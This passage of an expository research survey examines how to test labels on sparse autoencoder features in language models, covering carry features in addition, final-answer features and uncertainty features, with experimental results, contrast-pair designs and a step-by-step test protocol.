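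$$a_0 + b_0 \geq 10$$

A carry feature can add the last digits of the two numbers and fire when the total is above 9.5. This rule satisfies the parallelogram constraint. If two pairs of digits each sum to 10 or more, the four digits total at least 20, so if the pairs swap their second digits, at least one new pair must still sum to 10 or more.

On an operand plot, this feature would fill a triangle in the lower right of every ten-by-ten block, making 100 small triangles. A feature for the carry out of the tens would fill one large triangle, covering the 4,950 operand pairs that sum to 100 or more. Both patterns would be easy to recognise, and they don't look like the stripes, diagonals and grids in Claude's circuit.

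The carry into the hundreds is also a threshold on a sum, as long as the tens digits count ten times as much:

$$10(a_1 + b_1) + (a_0 + b_0) \geq 100$$

Addition carries into the hundreds column when the numbers formed by the last two digits sum to at least 100. For example, 358 + 247 has this carry because 58 + 47 = 105, but 352 + 247 does not because 52 + 47 = 99. The largest sum that doesn't carry is always 1 below the threshold, but the threshold grows tenfold with each column, so a feature for a carry through many columns would need very precise weights. A network can avoid this by computing each column's carry separately and combining the results, as some small models do.

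A feature with the expected triangles in its activation plot would explain only part of how a model carries, because later layers still have to combine the carry with the digits.

### The carry test in MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether researchers can find the carry inside a large model. The test swaps part of the model's vector between two sums. For example, 17 + 25 = 42 carries a 1 and 30 + 47 = 77 carries nothing, so moving only the carry from the second sum to the first should change the first answer to 32.

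The researchers tried several ways of choosing what to swap. One of them trained a mask to select the sparse autoencoder features that best passed the test. The scores are the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer at the best layer:

| What the researchers swapped | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 35% | 45% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 44% | 55% |
| Selected entries of the vector | 43% | 58% |
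| Directions trained to carry out the swap | 35% | 65% |

In Llama, autoencoder features did no better than the vector's raw entries. The scores are also inflated, because leaving the model alone would score about 25%. Half of the test used random pairs of sums, and about half of those pairs have the same carry, so the correct prediction for those is no change.

In the other half, the two sums always differed in the carry, as in 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. (The paper's main text describes such pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, but 7 + 5 produces a carry and 1 + 1 does not.) Replacing the first sum's carry with the second sum's lack of one should change the first answer to 82. But 82 is also the second sum's answer, so the swap would also pass if it moved the tens digit of the answer or the entire answer.

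Swaps at the last token of the prompt seemed to reveal a carry in Llama's middle layers, but Mueller and colleagues found "a total failure" when they looked at the random pairs separately. They concluded that the signal was likely the tens digit. They published separate results for the random pairs only for the whole vector and the trained directions. The autoencoder features scored lower than the trained directions on the same mixture of pairs, so there is little reason to treat their 55% as better evidence of a carry.

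Dividing the carry among several features would not explain the failure, because the mask could select any number of them. The carry could be in the part of the vector that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct, which the swaps left in place. It could also have a form that none of these methods can isolate. Or these models may have no separate carry variable, as Mueller and colleagues suggest.

### Building better contrast pairs

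A fairer test needs two sums with the same answer and different carries, such as 27 + 36 = 63 and 21 + 42 = 63. A feature that represents the answer, or either of its digits, should behave the same way on both. The pair is just as useful for swaps:

| First sum | Second sum | If only the carry moves | If the tens digit of the answer moves | If the whole answer moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
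| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 | 77 |
| 27 + 36 = 63 | 21 + 42 = 63 | 53 | 63 | 63 |

Such contrast pairs are plentiful. Among ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 that sum to 63, 36 have a carry out of the units and 28 don't, so that answer alone gives 1,008 contrast pairs. Answers ending in 9 have none, because the units digits would have to sum to 19 to produce a carry, and two digits sum to at most 18.

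No single kind of pair is enough, since the carry can't change unless some digit changes too. In 27 + 36 and 21 + 42, the units digits are much larger in the sum with the carry. Several kinds of pair, each with different confounds, can rule out more alternatives:

| With a carry | Without a carry | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 36 = 63 | 21 + 42 = 63 | The answer | The units digits and the total of the tens digits |
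| 27 + 36 = 63 | 21 + 32 = 53 | The tens digits being added and the last digit of the answer | The units digits and the tens digit of the answer |
| 28 + 32 = 60 | 28 + 31 = 59 | Every digit being added except one, which changes by 1 | Both digits of the answer |
| 25 + 35 = 60 | 29 + 40 = 69 | The tens digit of the answer | The sum without a carry has the largest digit |

Each alternative from the earlier table gets at least one of these sums wrong. The feature for answers ending in 0 does not fire on 27 + 36, which carries. The feature for two digits of at least 5 does not fire on 28 + 32, which also carries. The feature for digits that sum to 9 or more fires on 28 + 31, which does not carry. The 6-and-9 feature does not fire on any of the four sums that carry.

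No set of sums can distinguish a feature that detects carries from one that detects when the answer's last digit is smaller than one of the digits being added. When two digits produce a carry, the last digit of the answer is smaller than both of them, as in 7 + 6 = 13, and this never happens without a carry. Only the feature's inputs or its position could show which of the two it detects. At the equals sign, the model has not yet written the answer, so a feature that compared digits there would have to take the last digit from an earlier calculation.

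### Carry circuits in small transformers

The evidence of carries is much clearer in small transformers trained only on arithmetic. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied two-layer models that add three-digit numbers, with one token per digit. The first layer separates columns whose digits sum to ten or more from the rest. In the second layer, an attention head helps determine which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP adds it.

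Ablating that MLP left the model able to add digits but mostly unable to carry, as this account predicts. In sums without carries, the model still got 90–96% of the digits right at each position. In columns that should have received a carry, it got at most 14% right, and nearly all of the wrong digits were too low by exactly 1.

Carries that pass through several columns are harder. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model with a sub-task for making carries. The model could handle one column that sums to 9, but not several in a row. For 555 + 446, a model of this type gives 901 instead of 1,001, because the tens column receives a carry from the units but doesn't pass it on to the hundreds. A second model, trained from a different random start, used the same method and had the same weakness.

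Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, found how slightly larger models solve this problem. Each column other than the units starts with one of three values:

$$ST_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i + b_i \leq 8 \\ U & \text{if } a_i + b_i = 9 \\ 1 & \text{if } a_i + b_i \geq 10 \end{cases}$$

A value of *U* means the carry is undecided. The model replaces each *U* with the value of the column to its right, continuing until it reaches a 0 or a 1. The units never receive a carry, so their value is always 0 or 1. In 358 + 247, the values from left to right are 0, *U* and 1, so the tens take the value 1 and pass a carry to the hundreds.

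Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. All 27 of the accurate models that could add performed the same sub-tasks, though in different components. In one model, keeping 48 of its 152 components and replacing the others with their average activity preserved 94% of its accuracy on addition, while keeping 48 random components preserved none. In four models they examined more closely, the researchers swapped activity between sums so that only the deciding carry changed, and exactly the expected answer digits changed. Swaps that left the carry the same had no such effect.

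A feature for the undecided value *U* would be an important part of the carrying process, but its top-activating examples would all contain columns that sum to 9. The label "digits that sum to 9" would describe well when the feature fires but would not explain its role in carrying.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found a more complicated carry in a small model that multiplies four-digit numbers. With a space between digits, the model got 89% of products right, compared with 1% without spaces. They found the carry encoded as a position around a ring in the vector for the space just before each answer digit. Carries in multiplication can be as high as 30, so a sparse autoencoder might represent the ring with several features, each covering a different range, in which case the label "carry" would be too broad for any one of them.

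These researchers also had to choose their pairs carefully. They tried to move a carry from one multiplication to another, then checked whether the model gave the digit that the new carry implied. When they swapped in an average vector from multiplications with the other carry, without matching the column's own total, the model gave that digit about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. With matched totals, it did so 85–95% of the time. These figures come from swaps at every layer. Swapping only the vector before one middle digit, and leaving the last layer untouched, still produced that digit 84% of the time.

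Matching columns by their totals before the carry also creates a confound, as Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a column totals 17 before an incoming carry of 5, giving 22, and the researcher swaps in a vector from another column that totals 17 but has a carry of 10. The answer digit should change from 2 to 7 whether the vector contains the carry (10) or the column's final result (27). A source column that totals 14, also with a carry of 10, would distinguish the two, because moving the carry would give 27 and a digit of 7, while moving the result would give 24 and a digit of 4.

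These small models are well suited to be positive controls for autoencoder studies because they are known to compute carries, but no study mentioned here has used one this way. If an autoencoder trained on one of Quirke and colleagues' models had no recognisable carry feature, or had one that an explainer failed to label, the method would be at fault.

### Evidence from large models

Carry information in large language models is easy to find but hard to manipulate. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes to detect carries in three-digit sums from the vectors of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probes' accuracy began to rise around layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19.

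A probe's success may be weak evidence that the model represents carries, because a carry is a threshold on a sum. If a vector contains both digits in a simple form, a linear probe can add them and apply the threshold itself, even if the model has only stored the digits. The late rise in accuracy suggests that the model does some processing first, but it could be computing the size of the column's total rather than the carry.

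More direct evidence comes from models that write one digit at a time, starting from the left, and so need each carry before they write the digit it changes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found attention heads that bring this information to the point where the model writes the digit. They then stopped the two most important heads from attending to the next column's digits, and compared the effect with the same change to random heads in the same layer. The figures are accuracies on sums in which a carry moves one column:

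| Model | No change | Two carry heads | Two random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |

Without these heads, the models tended to answer as if there were no carry, so the first digit of 44 + 28 would be 6 instead of 7. This is the specific error expected if the carry label is correct, and the comparison with random heads shows that it doesn't come from general damage. However, the intervention removes everything those heads read from the next column, so they could be transferring the digits or their total for a later layer to convert into a carry. The mechanism is also limited, because when the carry had to pass through one more column, swapping a single head's information changed the probability of the right digit by only about 2 percentage points, compared with up to 50 for a simple carry.

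Wang and colleagues studied attention heads, so their results don't establish a label for any sparse feature. They do suggest looking for carry features in the output of those heads at the token where the model is about to write a digit. In MIB, by contrast, Llama 3.1 treats each number as one token and can write a two-digit answer in one step, so a separate carry is less necessary. Tokenization doesn't explain the poor results for Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into digits. That model is smaller than Gemma 7B, and the two studies changed different parts of the network.

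The carry may also be a matter of degree. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, where a column can receive a carry of 0, 1 or 2. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential", then rounds it down. If *r*₁ is the total of the digits one column to the right, *r*₂ the total two columns to the right, and so on, then

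$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots \qquad \text{carry} = \lfloor \Phi \rfloor$$

For the hundreds digit of 358 + 247, the potential is 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05, so the carry is 1. For 352 + 247, the potential is 0.99, so there is no carry. If the model's estimate of the potential has random noise, most of its mistakes will occur when the potential is close to a whole number. With a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, a potential of 0.99 would produce a false carry 42% of the time, while a potential of 0.5 would almost never produce one. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in the model's errors, and also found that the potential changed smoothly across a two-dimensional map of the model's final-layer vectors.

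A feature that tracked the total of the units digits would be easy to mislabel as a carry feature, because its strongest activations would all occur on sums with a carry. But it would fire almost as strongly on 27 + 32, where the units sum to 9, as on 27 + 33, where they sum to 10. A plot of average activation against the units total would show a steady slope for this feature and a step between 9 and 10 for a carry feature.

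Attempts to change the carry in large models have mostly failed. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) introduced a test that swaps the activity responsible for the tens digit from 347 + 482 = 829 into 347 + 231 = 578. In the first sum, 4 + 8 = 12, which gives a tens digit of 2 and carries 1 to the hundreds. If the swap moves only the tens digit, the model should answer 528. If it also moves the carry, the answer should be 628. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports that no earlier study of large models had found a representation that changes answer digits correctly, updates the carry and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.

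Dalton tried three methods on the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3 while it wrote out its working. Probes detected both incoming and outgoing carries, but steering with the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly. Dalton then used pairs of sums in which reversing one carry should change a single answer digit. Directions trained to reverse the carry produced the predicted answer for one of 64 new pairs in the version of the model before reinforcement learning, and for eight of 64 in the version after it. Replacing the model's vectors at eight consecutive tokens failed in all 64 attempts.

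These failures could mean that the carry is spread across the network, that it has a non-linear form or that the interventions were in the wrong place. They may also occur because, once the model has written that it carries a 1, it can get the carry from the text when predicting later tokens, and the interventions leave that text unchanged. Dalton found that, after reinforcement learning, blocking attention to statements about carries disrupted the model's later predictions more than blocking attention to random statements. A feature that detects a written carry could therefore affect the answer in worked solutions but play no part when the model completes "47 + 38 =" without written working.

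### Claude's description of its method

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but the features researchers traced in that conversation were the same ones they had found when the prompt contained only the sum.

The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate process. The traced circuit is incomplete, so a carry could still occur somewhere in the model, but Claude's reply is not evidence that it does.

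Examples collected from worked solutions written by language models would contain the phrase "carry the 1" beside thousands of sums with real carries. But those models may have calculated the sums another way, so even a perfect match between the phrase and the arithmetic would not show that a feature takes part in carrying.

### A test protocol for one candidate

Suppose that a feature fires at the equals sign in prompts such as "47 + 38 =", and that its top 20 examples all have a carry out of the units. The model writes each number as a single token. The following steps would test the label "carry out of the units":

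1. Write down the label, the token, the predictions and the pass marks before running any tests. A reasonable pass mark might be 95% for both precision and recall.
2. Record the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, of which 4,500 have a carry. Calculate precision and recall for the carry and for each alternative, such as "the answer ends in 0".
3. Plot the average activation for each total of the units digits, from 0 to 18, and look for a step between 9 and 10. If the feature came from a search through thousands, repeat the search for false thresholds such as 8 and 12. If it finds equally good features for those, ten is probably not special to the model.
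4. Check the four kinds of contrast pair separately, so that success on an easy kind can't hide failure on a hard one. Add three-digit sums such as 358 + 247 and 352 + 247, where the feature should fire only on the first.
5. Change the wording. Try sums in words, word problems and tables, then use token injection to add "carry" to text without arithmetic. The label predicts firing in the first group and silence in the second.
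6. Ablate the feature on sums with a carry, and ablate equally active features as controls. Only the first ablation should lower the answer by exactly 10, and the model should still be able to copy the two numbers.
7. Set the feature to its normal value for 27 + 36 while the model calculates 21 + 42. The answer should change from 63 to 73. If the intervention moved the answer instead of the carry, it would stay at 63.
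8. Look at the model's natural mistakes. If it sometimes answers 69 for 24 + 35, the feature should fire more often on those attempts than on correct ones with similar digits.
9. If the feature fails because it misses certain digit pairs, look for other features that fire on them and repeat the tests on the whole group. Run steps 2 to 4 on an autoencoder trained on a randomised copy of the model as well.

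The results may support a narrower label than the original one:

| Result | Label it supports |
|---|---|
| The feature fires on "carry the shopping home" but not on "46 + 25 =" | The word "carry" |
| Precision is high, but the feature fires on only a few digit pairs | Those digit pairs |
| Activation rises steadily with the total of the units digits | The size of the units total |
| The feature passes on the bare sums but fails when the wording changes | Carries in "a + b =" prompts |
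| The feature passes every firing test, but interventions have no specific effect | Fires on carries, with no evidence of use |
| The feature passes every firing test, and interventions change the answer by exactly 10 | Carry out of the units |

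## Final answer features

Solutions to mathematics problems tend to end in much the same way. The model stops working, writes a phrase such as "the final answer is", and puts the result in a box. A feature whose top-activating examples all show this moment could be responding to any part of it. In a solution to 47 + 38, these inputs would tell the possibilities apart:

| What the feature tracks | An input that fits this label and none of the others |
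|---|---|
| The answer's value | "Together they make 85, but let me check that" |
| The decision to stop and answer | "I've checked this twice, so I'm ready to answer" |
| A format marker, such as a box or a closing tag | "Put your result in a box: $\boxed{\phantom{00}}$", in the instructions before the problem |
| Position at the end of a text | The sign-off of a letter about a holiday |
| Any number after an equals sign | "40 + 30 = 70, and now the units" |

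Any two labels in the table give opposite predictions for both of their inputs. For example, a feature for the answer's value should fire on the 85 in the first row but not on the 70 in the last, while a feature for numbers after an equals sign should do the reverse.

The decision to stop is the hardest to test because it is a property of the model rather than the text. A reasonable proxy is the probability the model assigns to ending its reasoning at the next token. This works even on text a researcher wrote, since the model computes the same vectors for the same text whoever wrote it.

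Ordinary data rarely shows whether a feature responds to the phrase that introduces the final answer, the box around it, its value or the end of the text. The prompt in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), for instance, tells the model to end every solution with "The final answer is:" and a boxed result, so all four would appear together in nearly every example drawn from those solutions.

Some systems tie the decision to stop to a format marker by design. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) describes a model that reasons in vectors instead of written words. For versions without a tag to mark the end of reasoning, the model switches to writing its answer when its current vector, **s**, points in nearly the same direction as the starting vector of the token for a box:

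$$\cos(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{e}_{\text{box}}) > \gamma$$

In preliminary checks, the similarity to the boundary token stayed below about 0.2 during reasoning and rose sharply near the answer. In such a model, "about to write a box" and "ready to answer" could be the same feature.

### Features reported to fire on final answers

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) give the most direct report of a final answer feature in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features describe two models at once, on a reasoning version of Llama and the base model it came from. They examined the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it, using the 100 highest-activating texts for each feature from a set of 200,000. Two of the features that suppressed "wait" seemed to mark the end of a solution.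 Feature 32252 fired on the final answer in mathematical texts, and feature 1565 fired on the full stop that ended the reasoning.

The way the researchers selected these features suggests that "final answer" is too narrow a label for feature 32252. They estimated the effect of each feature *j* as

$$\hat{m}_j = f_j\,(\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \nabla M)$$

where *f* is the feature's activation, **d** is its direction, *M* is the probability of "wait", and ∇*M* describes how that probability changes with the model's vector. They calculated this at the token just before the first "wait" in each of 620 solutions and averaged the results. A feature that was always zero at those tokens would score exactly zero. Feature 32252 was among the 50 most negative, so it almost certainly fires at some points where the model is about to continue reasoning. It may respond to any result that the model has just stated,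 with the highest activations on the last one.

When Troitskii and colleagues steered the model on a single problem, several of the 100 features made it stop reasoning and answer, and steering in the opposite direction made it reason for longer. They don't say whether feature 32252 was one of these features.

Labels for whole sentences have a similar problem. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, averaged each sentence's token vectors and trained very small autoencoders, with 5 to 50 features, on the averages. A language model then labelled each feature from 100 top-activating sentences and 100 random ones on which it was the main feature. Several of the labels concern results:

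| Model | Label | Top-activating sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Answer declaration | "Therefore, the correct statement is $\boxed{B}$." |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Asserting propositions | A ruling in a legal problem, between answer tags |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Conclusion statements | A sentence that starts with "Therefore" and ends before giving the percentage |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Stating intermediate results | "So, the answer is volume." |

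The last sentence of the example reads like a final answer, but the label describes it as an intermediate result. The label could still be right, because reasoning models often state an answer and then go back to check it. Only the text after the sentence would show whether the answer was final, and the feature cannot respond to text that the model has not yet read or written.

### Intermediate and final results

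A result can appear many times in one solution. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes written reasoning as a series of chunks, each with its own intermediate answer, because large reasoning models often continue after they first reach a result. If a model reaches 85, confirms it in two more chunks and then states it as the answer, a feature for the value 85 could fire four times. If used to detect final answers, the feature would have 100% recall but only 25% precision.

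A model can also compute an intermediate result without writing it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards writing "9", as they would after "4 + 5 =", but also passed the 9 to later features that multiplied it by 3. Another group of features, which responded to the type of expression, indicated a further step and favoured the multiplication, and the model wrote "27" even though the push towards "9" remained.

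The same feature can therefore contribute to the final result in one prompt and an intermediate result in another. The label "adds 4 and 5" would fit both, but "the final answer is 9" would fit only the first. The output scores described earlier could easily suggest the second label, because they show which tokens a feature promotes, not whether the model writes them.

Lindsey and colleagues call this graph suggestive, and it covers only one prompt. Replacing the features for 4 + 5 with those for 4 + 6 would test whether they supply the intermediate result. If they do, the model should answer 30. If they only make the model more likely to write the sum, the probability of "10" might rise, but the multiplication should be unaffected.

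### The solution-completeness confound

Researchers sometimes look for reasoning features by comparing successful solutions with unsuccessful ones. Successful solutions are also more likely to be finished, so the comparison can select features that respond to a complete solution instead of good reasoning. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, examined this problem in their own autoencoder.

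The researchers started with a public collection of solutions written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They kept 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2, which they called good, and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5, which they called bad. They excluded very short, repetitive and non-English texts. The good solutions were still much longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453 for the bad ones. They then trained a JumpReLU autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama 3.1 8B's vectors for these texts. The reward affected only the choice of texts, not the autoencoder's loss.

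To measure how well the features separated the two classes, they used the silhouette score. For one solution, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its own class and *b* its average distance from those in the other class. Then

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the overall score is the average over all solutions. It is close to 1 when the classes form tight, distant groups and close to 0 when they overlap.

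With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005, so the classes overlapped almost completely. Keeping only the features that individually scored above 0.1 and reducing them to a few dimensions with UMAP raised the score to 0.79.

That increase comes partly from choosing and scoring the features on the same solutions. Among 16,384 features of random noise, some would be slightly higher on the good solutions by chance, and others on the bad ones. Adding up the 50 with the largest differences, after reversing the sign of those that are higher on bad solutions, would separate the same 2,000 solutions with an AUC of about 0.77. On new solutions, the AUC would be 0.5. Choosing features on one half of the data and scoring them on the other half avoids this.

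Chance probably doesn't fully explain the score of 0.79, because with 2,000 solutions a single feature unrelated to the reward would almost never reach 0.1. But the score is for a few features chosen because they separate these texts, and UMAP can widen the gaps between groups. The study gives no score for the selected features before UMAP, so it is hard to tell how much selection and UMAP each contributed.

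Nagilla and colleagues next tested whether the two classes could be separated without using the model's vectors. They trained simple classifiers on the text, using either its words and short phrases or a few structural cues:

| Information available to the classifier | AUC in cross-validation |
|---|---|
| All words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits | 0.85 |
| The same, without answer and structure cues | 0.83 |
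| The same, without digits or cues | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning block and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

On held-out solutions, the classifier that used all the words had an AUC of 0.75. The phrases it most associated with good solutions included "boxed", "final answer" and "therefore". Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and 100% closed their reasoning block, compared with 83% of the bad ones.

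Given these percentages, a box detector could be mistaken for a feature of good reasoning. It would fire on 990 good solutions and 690 bad ones, for a recall of 99% and a precision of 59%. Its AUC would be 0.65, close to the 0.70 that all three structural cues achieved together.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that completeness largely explains the separation. Their results make this plausible but don't establish it. Deleting the answer cues barely affected the text classifier, so the classes must also differ in other ways, perhaps in topic or vocabulary. The AUC of 0.70 for structure has a reported spread of 0.20 either way, a range that includes 0.50, or no separation. The classifiers also measure only what is in the text, not what the selected features respond to. A more direct test would compare good solutions with the roughly 690 bad ones that also have a box, matched for length, because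 the box could not explain any separation that remained.

As a further control, Nagilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with Llama Scope, an autoencoder for the same model trained on ordinary text. It did not separate the classes. Its overall score was 0.012, no single feature scored above 0.059, and the 50 features that differed most between the classes scored only 0.02 after UMAP. Selecting features and applying UMAP therefore does not produce a high score with every autoencoder. The researchers attribute their own autoencoder's 0.79 to its having fitted the particular texts they tested it on. They have not yet trained another autoencoder on unfiltered solutions from the same collection, which would show whether choosing texts by reward made any difference.

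Each result comes from a single run. Training lasted only 500 steps, with 16 items per step. If each item was one token's vector, the autoencoder saw 8,000 vectors, about half as many as it has features. The study labelled only two of the selected features, one for symbolic mathematics and one for words such as "formula" and "remember", and it does not claim that either contributes to the model's reasoning. The problem it identifies is still general, and is consistent with the finding by Ma and colleagues that contrasting two sets of texts often selects features that respond to cues.

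### Position features

A language model processes text only forwards, so a feature can respond to the end of a text only through signs that the end is near, such as a sign-off, or through the distance from the beginning.

Features that track position in the text are common. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied features in Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). They found that some had directions that tracked the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. If a feature's activation rises with distance from the start of the text, its top examples in a mathematics corpus will come from the ends of the longest solutions, where final answers appear. Placing a short solution after a long unrelated passage would reveal such a feature, because it would fire strongly throughout the solution.

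Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small models on artificial languages with exact rules, including one for arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands. They found a feature that seems to detect the end of an expression directly. It fired only on the last token, and its activations had a correlation of 0.984 with that description.

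In this language, the rules determine which token is last. The number of expressions still needed starts at 1. A digit reduces it by 1, and an operator that takes two operands increases it by 1. In ordinary symbols, "+ 3 × 2 5" gives

$$1 \xrightarrow{\;+\;} 2 \xrightarrow{\;3\;} 1 \xrightarrow{\;\times\;} 2 \xrightarrow{\;2\;} 1 \xrightarrow{\;5\;} 0$$

and the expression is complete when the count reaches 0. "Last token" and "expression complete" are therefore equally accurate labels. The second is probably the better explanation, since the model has to work out from the expression that nothing else can follow.

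An accurate label of this sort still doesn't show that the feature affects when the model stops. Menon and colleagues also found a feature that fired when exactly one more expression was needed, with a correlation of 0.972. When they set it to its maximum value, to zero and to the negative of its maximum, the model still wrote exactly as many expressions as it needed in all four examples they printed.

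### Format and delimiter features

Reasoning models usually put their written reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. A feature that fires on the closing tag could look like a final answer feature because an answer nearly always follows.

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, defined reasoning features as those that fire on the two tags and nowhere else in a standard prompt that mentions both. These features may have some role in reasoning, but the definition guarantees only that they respond to the tags. They could just as well detect tags in general, and the prompt contains no reasoning on which to test this.

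The researchers then trained 26 reasoning models, each using an autoencoder from a different layer. If the features represented the ability to reason, we might expect layers with more of them to produce better models. The model with the best average score, 49.4%, came from a layer with none of these features, while the model from the layer with the most, five, scored 47.7%. Across all 26 layers, the correlation between the number of features and the score is about −0.2.

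Wang and colleagues argue that the overall pattern is still informative because both the features and the scores form three clusters across the layers. The clusters for the feature counts, which come from the base model, are centred near layers 5, 15 and 23, and the score clusters near layers 6, 15 and 23. But dividing the 26 layers into three equal groups would also give centres near layers 6, 15 and 23, so the match is weak evidence of a connection.

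A format label is more convincing when it comes from varied examples. Cheng and colleagues described feature 10770, the most active one when their model answered without written reasoning, as a "structural formatter". One of its printed examples is the end of aligned equations, just after a result of 919. That example alone would also fit "final answer" or "number after an equals sign". The other two examples are an infinity sign and an "implies" arrow in the middle of formulas, which make a label about mathematical notation more likely.

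When Cheng and colleagues suppressed three reasoning features, the output lost formal mathematics, as mentioned earlier, and boxed answers almost disappeared too, with a retention rate of 0% for two features and 10% for the third. The output also became 107% to 454% longer.

The drop in boxed answers may have occurred because the model got stuck in its reasoning, rather than because the features encode format as well as reasoning. The researchers suppressed the features only during reasoning, and the model normally boxes its answer afterwards. The output also became more repetitive, which is consistent with the model getting stuck. Counting boxes only in outputs where the model finished reasoning would help show whether it lost the formatting or failed to reach the answer. Format and calculation can also be separate, as in the reinforcement-learning study described earlier, where ablating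 formatting features barely changed accuracy.

### A test set for final answer features

The most useful definition of a final answer is the number that the model gives as its answer, whether or not it is correct. For the problem 47 + 38, five short texts distinguish this from the main alternatives. Each entry shows whether a feature with that label should fire:

| Test text | Correct value | Number given as the answer | Box | End of the solution |
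|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer without a box: "The answer is 85", as the last line | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A wrong answer in a box: "The answer is $\boxed{75}$", as the last line | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A non-answer in a box: "First, copy the sum: $\boxed{47 + 38}$" | No | No | Yes | No |
| The value in mid-solution: "That makes 85, but let me check" | Yes | No | No | No |
| The answer before the working: "The answer is 85. Here is why" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

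Only the last text distinguishes the label "number given as the answer" from "end of the solution". None of the five texts contains an equals sign, so a feature for numbers after an equals sign should stay at zero on all of them.

A program can generate these texts for thousands of sums. The set should include sums whose correct answer is 75, because a feature that fires on 85 but not on 75 may just be responding to the number 85. The activation should also be recorded at every token. In LaTeX, the typesetting language that these models use for mathematics, the box command comes before the number inside it. A feature that is already active at that command is more likely to be responding to the format or to the decision to answer than to the number.

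A researcher can test whether a feature controls the decision to stop by steering with it partway through a solution. If it does, the model should give whatever result it has reached so far, such as 70 after "40 + 30 = 70, and now the units". If the model instead answers 85 in the middle of several different sums, the feature is promoting that particular number.

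## Uncertainty features

Four meanings of the label "uncertainty" come apart in a single sum. The answer to 4,738 + 2,594 is 7,332. In each row below, a model shows one kind of uncertainty and none of the others:

| Kind of uncertainty | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Hedging words | On every attempt, it writes "Maybe 7,332? Let me check" |
| A spread-out distribution over the next token | It may begin with "7,332", "The" or "It's", but it always gives 7,332 |
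| A low chance of being correct | It answers 7,232 nearly every time, missing the carry into the hundreds |
| A tendency to abstain | It writes "I need a calculator for that", but gives 7,332 if the prompt demands a number |

Most readers would trust the fluent 7,232 over the hedged 7,332, although only the hedged answer is right.

Researchers usually measure how spread out a distribution is by its entropy:

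$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*. If the three openings in the second row are equally likely, the entropy is log 3, or about 1.10. If the model always begins the same way, it is 0. High entropy in this case reflects a choice of wording, not doubt about the number. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, make the same point, that token entropy mixes uncertainty about language with uncertainty about facts.

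An automatic label may not specify any of these meanings. One Llama 3.1 8B feature on Neuronpedia is labelled "uncertainty and questions regarding answers". The tokens it promotes most are all forms of the word "answer", including the Chinese word, and the page has no stored examples. The label "mentions of answers" would fit this evidence at least as well.

### ReasonScore

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for features that are active when a reasoning model hesitates, considers alternatives or reconsiders a step. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. Their method for choosing features, ReasonScore, starts from words:

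1. Take a set of problems that have both a reference solution and one written by DeepSeek-R1, and find the words that are much more frequent in R1's solutions.
2. Remove words that are very common in books, then choose by hand the ten that best indicate reasoning. The aim is to capture introspective language of the "maybe" and "wait" kind.
3. Mark a window around each occurrence of these words, from two tokens before to three tokens after.
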